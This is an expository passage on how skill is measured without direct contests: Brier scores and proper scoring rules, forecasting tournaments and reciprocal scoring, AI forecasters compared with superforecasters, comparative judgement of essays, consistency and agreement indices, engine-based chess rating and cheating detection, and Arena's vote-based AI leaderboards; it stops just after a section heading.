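The test can give information that a rating can't. When the researchers analysed the smaller groups of questions separately, the scores fell into four clusters, including one for tactics and positional play and another for memory. Two players with the same rating may therefore have different strengths. The test may also help when a rating is out of date. *Science of Chess*, whose author stopped competing at about 14 and returned in his forties, suggests that a test like this could have estimated his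 strength before he played any new rated games.

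## How is forecasting skill measured?

The Amsterdam Chess Test can measure skill without an opponent because its questions already have answers. Forecasts of next year's elections or oil prices can be scored only once the results are known. A judge who can't follow an economist's reasoning about inflation can still compare the forecast with the official figure when it comes out, just as Goldman's novice can check the sky on the day of a predicted eclipse. People can therefore assess forecasters who know far more than they do, as long as the forecasters commit in advance to a clear question and a date.

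Most forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. An event with an 80 per cent chance of happening should fail to occur one time in five. Judges need a way to score each forecast and enough forecasts for luck to average out.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast, *q*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

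Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25. Some tournaments double the score, so the same person would score 0.5.

Squaring the difference rewards honesty. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows why. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the average score is:

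*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, and 0.20 for saying either 60 or 100 per cent. A rule that used the difference without squaring it would encourage exaggeration, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80 per cent but only 0.20 for saying 100.

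A scoring rule like this, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe, is called a proper scoring rule. Log loss is another, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and the penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives a 0 per cent chance to something that then happens.

Prizes can undo this incentive. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a World Cup forecasting contest in the University of York's mathematics department. If only the winner gets a prize, contestants just behind the leader near the end do better to gamble on extreme forecasts. MacKay, who was leading in 2010, made his last few forecasts more cautious than his actual beliefs. He then realised that these forecasts almost exactly matched the bookmakers' probabilities, which the second-placed contestant had been submitting all along.

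The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and MacKay shows how to separate them. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, with rain on 70 per cent of the days in one and 30 per cent in the other. Forecasting 50 per cent every day scores 0.25. Forecasting 70 per cent for the first group and 30 per cent for the second scores 0.21, an improvement of 0.04 from telling wet days from dry ones. If the forecaster says 90 and 10 per cent instead, discrimination is unchanged, but overconfidence raises the score by 0.04, back to 0.25.

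### Hard and easy questions

Where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the weather, far better than the 0.21 of the skilled forecaster in the wetter place. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

The same problem arises within a tournament if people choose which questions to answer and when. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that forecasts became steadily more accurate as the date for settling a question approached. Someone who answers late, or picks easy questions, will look more skilled than they are.

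Comparing each person's score with the average on the same question removes much of this distortion. Suppose Ana scores 0.06 on an easy question where the average is 0.04, and Ben scores 0.30 on a hard one where the average is 0.40. Ana has the better raw score, but she did slightly worse than average on her question, while Ben did much better than average on his. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common version that also divides the difference from the average by how widely scores vary on that question.

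Another version compares each person with the crowd's combined forecast, which is harder to beat than the average individual score. If two people give an event chances of 60 and 100 per cent and it happens, they score 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08. The average of their forecasts, 80 per cent, scores 0.04.

These relative scores resemble Elo ratings, in which a win counts for more against a stronger opponent. In chess the opponent supplies the difficulty, and in forecasting the question does. Bo, Budescu and colleagues, in *An IRT forecasting model*, make the resemblance closer by borrowing a method from exam design, which estimates each person's skill and each question's difficulty together. In a basic version for right-or-wrong answers, the chance that a person of skill θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is:

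1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. If *a* is the same for every question, the model is the Bradley–Terry model with the question as the opponent.

Unlike chess players, forecasters don't take points from one another, and all of them can do well on the same question. A forecaster can also get the crowd's score without any skill by copying its forecast, whereas a chess player can't use an opponent's skill. A relative score, like an Elo rating, depends on who else is in the pool. Beating careless forecasters by a wide margin may take less skill than matching good ones.

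### How much of a score is luck

If every event in a tournament has a 50 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly says 50 per cent each time scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster who always says 60 per cent scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for a slightly worse average of 0.26. MacKay calculates that the second forecaster still has a 16 per cent chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance after 400. Relative to luck, the first forecaster's advantage on each question is about the same as a chess player's advantage in each game against an opponent rated 35 points lower, assuming no draws.

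Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but MacKay gives a limit on the effect of luck that doesn't require them. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, luck typically changes the gap between their average scores after *N* questions by at most δ/√*N*. For forecasts that differ by 10 percentage points, this limit is 0.01 after 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence that one forecaster is better. MacKay won the 2010 contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

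By the same test, a comparison on only 16 questions shows very little. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts with betting-market prices the day before the US elections. The forecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 8 percentage points, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 0.015.

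Luck matters even more at the top of a large field. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The better of two forecasters usually won. For example, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with an error of 15 points 78 per cent of the time. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate forecasters made many different errors, and in such a large group some of them happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes.

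The effect was weaker when even the best forecasters were off by at least 5 points. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were independent. Real forecasters read much of the same news and tend to make the same mistakes, so the simulation may exaggerate how often a mediocre forecaster wins.

### Does forecasting skill last?

If top rankings were mostly luck, one year's leaders would usually fall back to the average the next year. The best evidence on this comes from tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. After each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, it picked roughly the top 2 per cent and called them superforecasters.

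Researchers have measured in several ways how well forecasters' results on one set of questions predict their results on another. The first figure below comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the project, as reported in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). The others come from Atanasov and Himmelstein's review.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy from one year to the next | 0.65 |
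| Accuracy on two random halves of the questions, over four seasons | 0.75 |
| Leaderboard ranks, second and third seasons | 0.37 |
| Leaderboard ranks, third and fourth seasons | 0.44 |
| Two sets of questions in a later IARPA tournament, first season | 0.36 |
| The same, second season | 0.54 |

All of these figures are well above zero, so some people really are better forecasters than others. The figures differ partly because the studies used different scores and different people. Random halves also cover the same period, so they don't capture changes in a person's effort from one year to the next. When people traded in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, their earnings in successive seasons correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18.

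Slate Star Codex also reports that about 70 per cent of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27 per cent of the people in the top 2 per cent should still be there a year later. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the project put superforecasters together in elite teams, where working with other good forecasters probably improved their results (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*). The standard for keeping the status may also have been looser than a place in the top 2 per cent.

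Credentials are a much poorer guide to accuracy. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, level of education and a common measure of a researcher's publication record each had a correlation with accuracy of 0.15 at most. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy somewhat better. Himmelstein and colleagues found the tests useful for choosing forecasters who had no record yet, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in.

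### Questions that resolve too late to score

Some forecasts can't be checked for decades, or ever. In 2020, governments wanted to know how many lives a mask mandate would save. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that comparing forecasts of deaths with and without a mandate could mislead, because a severe outbreak also makes a mandate more likely. Governments needed to know the difference a mandate would make with everything else equal, which nobody can observe.

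One way to judge long-term forecasts is to trust people who do well on questions that resolve sooner. In a 2005 study by Tetlock, forecasters' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term questions, though even the long-term questions had to resolve in time for him to score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* applies this approach to 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

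Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for the most accurate forecasts, and a second competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw for the same prizes. The table gives each group's median error (lower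 is better) in standard deviations from the control group's average.

| Group | Error in main forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the two groups with incentives were almost equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On the second measure, which also covered the high and low estimates people gave for each quantity, the group paid for accuracy did slightly but significantly better.

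The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match a good panel as to match reality. But the panel was accurate, so both kinds of payment rewarded the same answers, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when the panel is wrong.

Suppose both groups share a false assumption that leads them to estimate that pandemics will kill 500 million people in the next century, when the true figure will be 50 million. Everyone still collects the full prize. A forecaster who notices the mistake loses money by correcting it, unless the other group is likely to notice it too. Adding more people doesn't remove a shared error, as with the lay judges who all favoured a confident singer.

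Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer, such as the first figure from a web search. Karger and colleagues argue that this becomes less likely if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work properly. To discourage bias, they recommend choosing people who have been well calibrated in the past. They also recommend large groups, so that useful information is unlikely to reach only one side. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent.

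Karger and colleagues then had two teams of 12 proven forecasters use the method to rank COVID-19 policies by how many deaths each would prevent. The researchers consider the ranking reasonable in hindsight, but nobody can check it against deaths under policies that the United States never adopted. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where a shared error could go uncorrected for the longest time.

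### AI systems against top human forecasters

AI forecasters are harder to test than human ones because information about the outcomes can leak to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system matched superforecasters on questions from an earlier study. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, warns that such leaks make tests on already resolved questions error-prone.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. At first, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI models.

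Since the human and AI forecasters have mostly answered different questions, the benchmark has to allow for difficulty. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty. Since March 2026, it has converted the average of these adjusted scores to an index:

100 × (1 − √average score)

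An average of 0.25, the score for always saying 50 per cent, becomes 50, an average of 0.09 becomes 70, and a perfect score becomes 100. The two types of question count equally towards the overall result.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

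But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical link between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human result from two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound, and the same problem arises when comparing chess players from different decades.

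Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each one. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none scored significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A near-tie between them on these questions may therefore show mainly that both stayed close to the market price.

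Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the gap in time by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer of 2026.

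*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot held first place on 20 August 2026, and bots held five of the top ten places. Aldous's simulations are a reason not to read much into who is first. But the two Metaculus results and ForecastBench all put the best AI systems at about the level of the best human forecasters.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) agrees that AI has reached this level on traditional questions and asks how far that success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. For example, a forecast of how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash can't be scored if the Democrats lose.

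## How can skill be rated when there is no score?

No later event shows which of two school essays is better. Examiners still have to rate the writers, and somebody has to decide which examiners to trust. Researchers have developed several methods for rating skill without an answer key. One way to test such a method is to use it on a task that has right answers, calculate the ratings without those answers, and then compare the ratings with people's actual accuracy.

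### Choosing the better of two essays

In comparative judgement, assessors look at pairs of essays and say which in each pair is better. A computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices, as if each were a game between two essays, and gives every essay a score and a standard error. Assessors give no marks, so the method avoids the common problem that one assessor's 7 may be another's 5. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain that it is especially useful for qualities that are hard to define, such as a pupil's understanding of a concept. Researchers have also used it on mathematical proofs, cold-brew coffee and posts in the Brazilian cabinet. For the cabinet posts, 142 legislators chose the one in each pair that their party would prefer.

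A hundred essays form 4,950 pairs, usually too many to compare. Kinnear and colleagues found that ten times as many comparisons as essays are generally enough. For a hundred essays that means 1,000 comparisons, and each essay appears in about 20 of them because every comparison involves two essays.

They reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons from earlier research and calculated the reliability of the scores in two ways. The first, scale separation reliability, is:

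(*SD*² − *MSE*) / *SD*²

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the essays' scores and *MSE* is the average of their squared standard errors. If the standard deviation is 2 and every standard error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84, so chance accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in the scores.

To calculate the second measure, split-halves reliability, researchers divide the assessors into two random groups, fit the model to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues did this 100 times for each data set and took the median. The typical result was 0.91 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second. The second is lower partly because each group makes only half the comparisons, and a standard correction for this would raise 0.79 to 0.88. But in one session with only nine novice assessors, the first measure was 0.76 and the second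 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for at least 0.8 on the first measure, instead of the usual 0.7.

Some systems use earlier results to choose each new pair, typically matching essays that have done about equally well. This saves work, but it makes the scores look more reliable than they are. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which random data produced a scale separation reliability above 0.8.

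A small example suggests why. Suppose assessors judge four essays by tossing coins, and A beats B while C beats D. If the next round pairs the two winners and the two losers, one essay will finish with two wins and another with none, and no result will contradict that order. If the next round instead pairs A with D and B with C, the four results could form a cycle, which would be a sign that the choices were unreliable. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, to stop investigating an adaptive system of its own.

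Tests against known answers support comparing instead of scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments with online workers, five of them on tasks with known answers. Researchers collected some comparisons directly and derived others from workers' numerical scores. The direct comparisons often contained fewer errors and typically took less time. In principle, a pair of scores contains more information than a choice because it also shows the size of the difference, but this is no advantage if people make more mistakes when scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons gave more accurate final estimates only when their errors were small enough. It recommends trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known.

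Scores can be highly reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure. If every assessor prefers longer essays, any two groups of assessors will produce nearly the same ranking, and reliability will be close to 1, but the scores will measure length. Low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors were careless. In sessions where members of the public compared coffee, ice cream or pizza, scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people have different tastes.

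### Giving the same answer twice

Comparative judgement rates the essays. Rating the examiners is a separate problem, and it also arises with magistrates, auditors and doctors, whose work consists largely of judgements that nobody can check. The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, published in 2003. They argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again. Their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, is a ratio:

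CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In this formula, discrimination means only that the judge gives different scores to different cases. Unlike the sense used so far, it doesn't require the better cases to get the better scores.

In this invented example, three examiners mark the same three essays twice, some weeks apart.

| Essay | True quality | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
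| First | 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 8, 9 |
| Second | 5 | 5, 6 | 3, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 8, 9 | 5, 9 | 2, 3 |
| CWS | | 36 | 1 | 36 |

Examiner A's average marks for the three essays are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Discrimination is this sum multiplied by the number of readings (2) and divided by the number of essays minus one (2), which gives 18. For inconsistency, each of the six marks is 0.5 away from its essay's average, so the squared distances add up to 1.5. Dividing this by the number of repeated readings (3) gives 0.5. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 18 / 0.5 = 36.

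Examiner B's two marks for each essay are four points apart, so discrimination and inconsistency are both 8 and the index is 1. Examiner C ranks the essays backwards, but as consistently as Examiner A ranks them correctly, so C also scores 36. B scores far below C even though B's average marks put the essays in the right order. An examiner who marked purely by word count would score higher still, because the marks would never change and the inconsistency would be zero.

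*Who's the Best?* (2014), a later paper on the index, compares a judge to a measuring instrument. An instrument's discrimination and consistency are easy to observe, but confirming that it measures the right thing requires ground truth. The index measures skill only if consistent people also tend to be right.

In *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), Weiss, Brennan and colleagues tested whether this holds on two tasks with right answers. In the first, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of two-digit and three-digit numbers in their heads under time pressure, and saw every problem twice. Their ranking on the index correlated at 0.46 with their ranking for accuracy. In the second, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The researchers calculated the index only from how far the ball travelled, without using the target's distance or whether the putt was straight,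 and the correlation was 0.68.

With so few people, the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.75 for arithmetic and from 0.2 to 0.9 for golf. Another measure, how close each person came to the group's average answer, did better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf.

The index can still reveal things that results miss. In a simulation of air traffic control, trainees' index scores kept rising after their number of accidents had stopped falling. But the index suits only judgements that people can repeat, and every candidate has to face essentially the same cases. A critic who remembers the first review will seem perfectly consistent in the second. Weiss and colleagues say that the index can't assess an actor's performance or a professor's lecture, and that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can still score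 well on it.

### Agreeing with the others

The rival measure worked because most of the students and golfers were roughly right. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has cancer. It rates people by how often their decisions match everyone else's.

The reasoning starts from the formula for how often a person agrees with an adviser. Suppose two doctors are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, a colleague is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. The difference between the two doctors' expected rates of agreement with the colleague is:

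(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(2*b* − 1)

If a colleague is right 70 per cent of the time, a doctor who is 10 percentage points more accurate than another will agree with that colleague 4 percentage points more often. If the colleague is only guessing, both doctors will agree with the colleague equally often, and if the colleague is usually wrong, the better doctor will agree less often. Averaging agreement over many colleagues removes the need to know which ones are good, as long as they are right more than half the time on average.

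Kurvers and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy in four sets of data where the right answers were known.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

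They also picked people by how often they agreed with others on some cases and measured their accuracy on different cases. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers reliably. The best performers made similar decisions, while the weak ones were wrong in many different ways. In simulations where some people copied an opinion leader, the link between agreement and accuracy weakened but almost always remained.

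The method fails on cases that most people get wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked". On those, the people who agreed most with others were not the most accurate. For example, suppose ten dermatologists each diagnose 100 lesions, of which 80 are clear and 20 are deceptive. Nine of them get all the clear ones right and all the deceptive ones wrong, and the tenth gets all 100 right. The tenth agrees with each colleague on 80 per cent of cases, while the other nine average about 98 per cent agreement because they agree completely with one another. Ranking by agreement would put the only perfect dermatologist last, even though everyone in the group is right at least 80 per cent of the time.

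The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes independent mistakes, and here nine people make the same ones. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail this way, though they saw no sign of it in their four datasets. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching another group's median, has the same weakness.

People's confidence in their answers is not a reliable substitute for a score. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people's answers after they had given them and always took the more confident one. The chosen answers were more accurate than those of the pair's better member on most questions, but less accurate on questions most people got wrong. He concluded that confidence reflects how widely other people share an answer, not how accurate it is.

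A more promising clue is what people expect others to say. Suppose 60 per cent of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40 per cent correctly choose Canberra. Those who choose Sydney may never have considered Canberra, and predict that only 10 per cent will choose it. Those who choose Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake, and predict 40 per cent. The average prediction for Canberra is 22 per cent, well below the 40 per cent who chose it, which suggests that the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Prelec and colleagues showed in 2017 that this method can find correct answers that a majority vote would miss.

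Grüning and Krueger (2022), in *Vox Peritorum*, used the same data to ask whether confidence and predictions together could reveal expertise. The data came from 97 people who answered questions about US state capitals, general knowledge or photographs of skin lesions. They also said how confident they were and estimated how many others would give each answer.

| Answer | Average confidence | Share of others expected to agree |
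|---|---|---|
| Right, with the majority | 79% | 60% |
| Right, in the minority | 71% | 52% |
| Wrong, with the majority | 73% | 60% |
| Wrong, in the minority | 68% | 55% |

Grüning and Krueger looked for experts among people who were right when most were wrong. These people were slightly more confident than those whose minority answers were wrong, and they expected slightly less agreement. The differences are real but tiny. If confidence follows a bell curve, a correct minority answer would be given with more confidence than a wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time. On questions that most people got wrong, the majority was also slightly more confident than the correct minority, as Koriat's explanation would predict.

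These results describe expert answers but don't yet provide a way to find experts. Grüning and Krueger needed the answer key to sort the answers into groups, and they analysed individual answers, not people. Someone who gives a correct minority answer once may just have guessed well.

### Rating a player from the moves alone

When only one chess player sees a good move, an engine can confirm it, so other players don't need to agree. Ken Regan, the computer scientist who commented on FIDE's ratings, uses engines to estimate a player's strength from their moves, without counting wins.

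An engine first gives a value to each available move, measured in pawns. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, a lecture by Regan, then estimates how likely a player is to choose each one. In the basic version of his model, if the best move has probability *p*₁, a move that is worse by δ pawns has probability:

*p*₁ × *e*^(−(δ/*s*)^*c*)

The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. A low *s* means the player notices small differences between moves, which Regan associates with the strategic style of the former world champion Anatoly Karpov. A high *c* means the player rarely makes big mistakes, even in complicated positions. Regan's example is Mikhail Tal, a champion famous for his attacks.

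Suppose a position has three possible moves: the best one, one that is 0.2 pawns worse, and a blunder that costs a whole pawn. With invented values of *s*, and *c* set to 1 for both players, the model gives these probabilities:

| Player | Best move | Slightly worse move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (*s* = 0.2) | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Weaker (*s* = 1) | 46% | 37% | 17% |

One good move hardly distinguishes the two players, since both are more likely to play it than any other move. But the stronger player is about 100 times as likely to find the best move in ten such positions in a row. To rate a real player, Regan finds the values of *s* and *c* that best explain all the player's moves and converts them to the Elo scale.

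Regan points out in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (2015) that Elo ratings rest on little data. Even professionals rarely play more than 100 games a year, while a good election poll often needs about 1,200 people. Each game contains dozens of moves, so analysing moves provides many more observations. Chess suits this method because players choose from a fixed list of moves, the games are on record, and engines are much better than people. In 2024 the leading engines were rated about 3,500.

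The quality of a player's moves still varies a great deal from game to game. *Guess the Elo*, by Soergel, Chnaras and Song, tried a simpler method on more than a million tournament games. The accuracy of a player's moves in one game correlated only 0.33 with the player's rating. Estimates based on it fell within 300 points of the true rating 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when everyone was given the average rating. When ten games were averaged for each player, the typical error was about 170 to 180 points, and the estimates explained up to half of the variation in ratings. Unlike Regan's method, which considers the alternatives to each move, this one didn't allow for the difficulty of each position, so his estimates should be better for the same number of games.

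Regan mainly uses the model to catch players who secretly consult an engine. The investigator measures how well someone played, predicts how well a player of that rating should have played in the same positions, and works out how unusual the difference is. Regan compares this to saying that a cyclist can't climb a hill that fast, which is a different kind of evidence from a blood test.

Suppose the model predicts that an honest player will choose the engine's favourite move in 55 of 100 positions, and the player chooses it in 75. If the choices are independent, an honest player would reach at least 75 about once in 35,000 attempts. But if all of the roughly 560,000 rated players took the same test once, about 16 honest ones would reach 75. An unusual score is much stronger evidence when there was already another reason to suspect the player. Soergel and colleagues concluded that their model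 can't indicate cheating from a single game.

Someone who consults an engine for only one decisive move per game would be much harder to catch, since the other moves would look normal. The method also treats the engine's evaluation as correct, so it would count a move better than the engine's choice as a mistake. This hardly matters in chess, but most fields have no evaluator so clearly better than the people it judges.

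### Holding intellectuals to the standards of athletes

Public intellectuals are especially hard to rate. In *Can we hold intellectuals to similar public standards as athletes?* (2020), the forum writer Ozzie Gooen asks why people know so much more about the quality of athletes. He notes that anyone curious about the basketball player LeBron James can look through tables of statistics, while someone who wonders how far to trust the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has to check a sample of his claims, learn enough psychology to follow his critics, count his citations or ask friends. Gooen would also like separate ratings for different subjects and periods, because a person can be reliable on psychology and simplistic on philosophy.

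He argues that the lack of good measures also affects the work, because writers have less reason to be careful and more reason to look impressive if readers can't tell careful thinking from careless thinking. He therefore suggests developing public standards and measures for anyone who has a large following and makes claims about important, uncertain subjects. He expects complaints about privacy and about readers misunderstanding the numbers, and guesses that athletes once made the same complaints.

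Several readers of the post thought the comparison fails because sports have rules that define winning. One called the idea fundamentally impossible, arguing that any scoring system has to take some concepts for granted, while intellectuals are there largely to challenge such concepts and propose better ones. Another pointed out that scoring people's forecasts would credit only those who make frequent, specific predictions, and not the theorists whose ideas the forecasters used.

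Gooen replied that even in sport the usual statistics don't perfectly capture a player's value, and that baseball analysts took decades to develop good ones. People also evaluate students, doctors and government officials, whose work is hard to measure too. He thought evaluators would start with subjective reviews and gradually add statistics. His reply answers the objection that such ratings are impossible, but it gives up much of the comparison with athletes, because a subjective review depends on a judge who can recognise good work.

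Readers also worried that people would game the measures. Universities already use citation counts in hiring, and scholars can raise their counts by working on fashionable subjects or exchanging citations with friends. Chess ratings can be gamed too, as Bloodgood's rise in prison showed. Chess federations can restrict which games count, but intellectuals mostly choose their own questions.

One reader suggested a network of trust, in which each person would start with a few thinkers they already trusted, add the people those thinkers trusted, and so on. No central authority would have to choose the raters. But if the first few thinkers share a mistake, they will probably recommend others who share it, and there would be no results to correct the ratings. Gooen later called his own post over-rated and said it offered little factual evidence.

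## What do ratings of AI systems based on human votes measure?

AI chatbots already have public ratings of the kind Gooen wanted for intellectuals, and the best-known ones come from users' votes on the website Arena. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in early 2026. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes on text, images, video and other work by AI models. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

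### From a prompt to a rating

A comparison, which Arena calls a battle, starts when a user types a prompt. The site shows answers from two unnamed models, and the user picks the better one or declares a tie. The names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes don't count towards the ratings if the user could already see the names.

A program then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. In the version that *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes, each decisive vote counts as two matches with the same result, and a tie counts as one win and one loss. The program puts the strengths on a scale like the one used in chess and shifts them so that one older AI model always has a rating of 1,114.

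On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the usual formula, a seven-point gap means users prefer the leader about 51 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. They prefer it to the model in 15th place, 34 points behind, only 55 per cent of the time.

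Arena also publishes error bars. In September, the top two models scored 1,507 ± 5 and 1,505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. These ranges overlap, so either model could really be ahead. Separating two models two points apart would take roughly 116,000 votes comparing those two directly.

Arena shows this uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks, based on the range its rating could fall in. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose entire rating range is above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose rating range extends above the bottom of its own. Arena considers two models tied if their possible ranks overlap. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a new model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the list. With only 1,000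 votes, its rating has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

### A result that is an opinion

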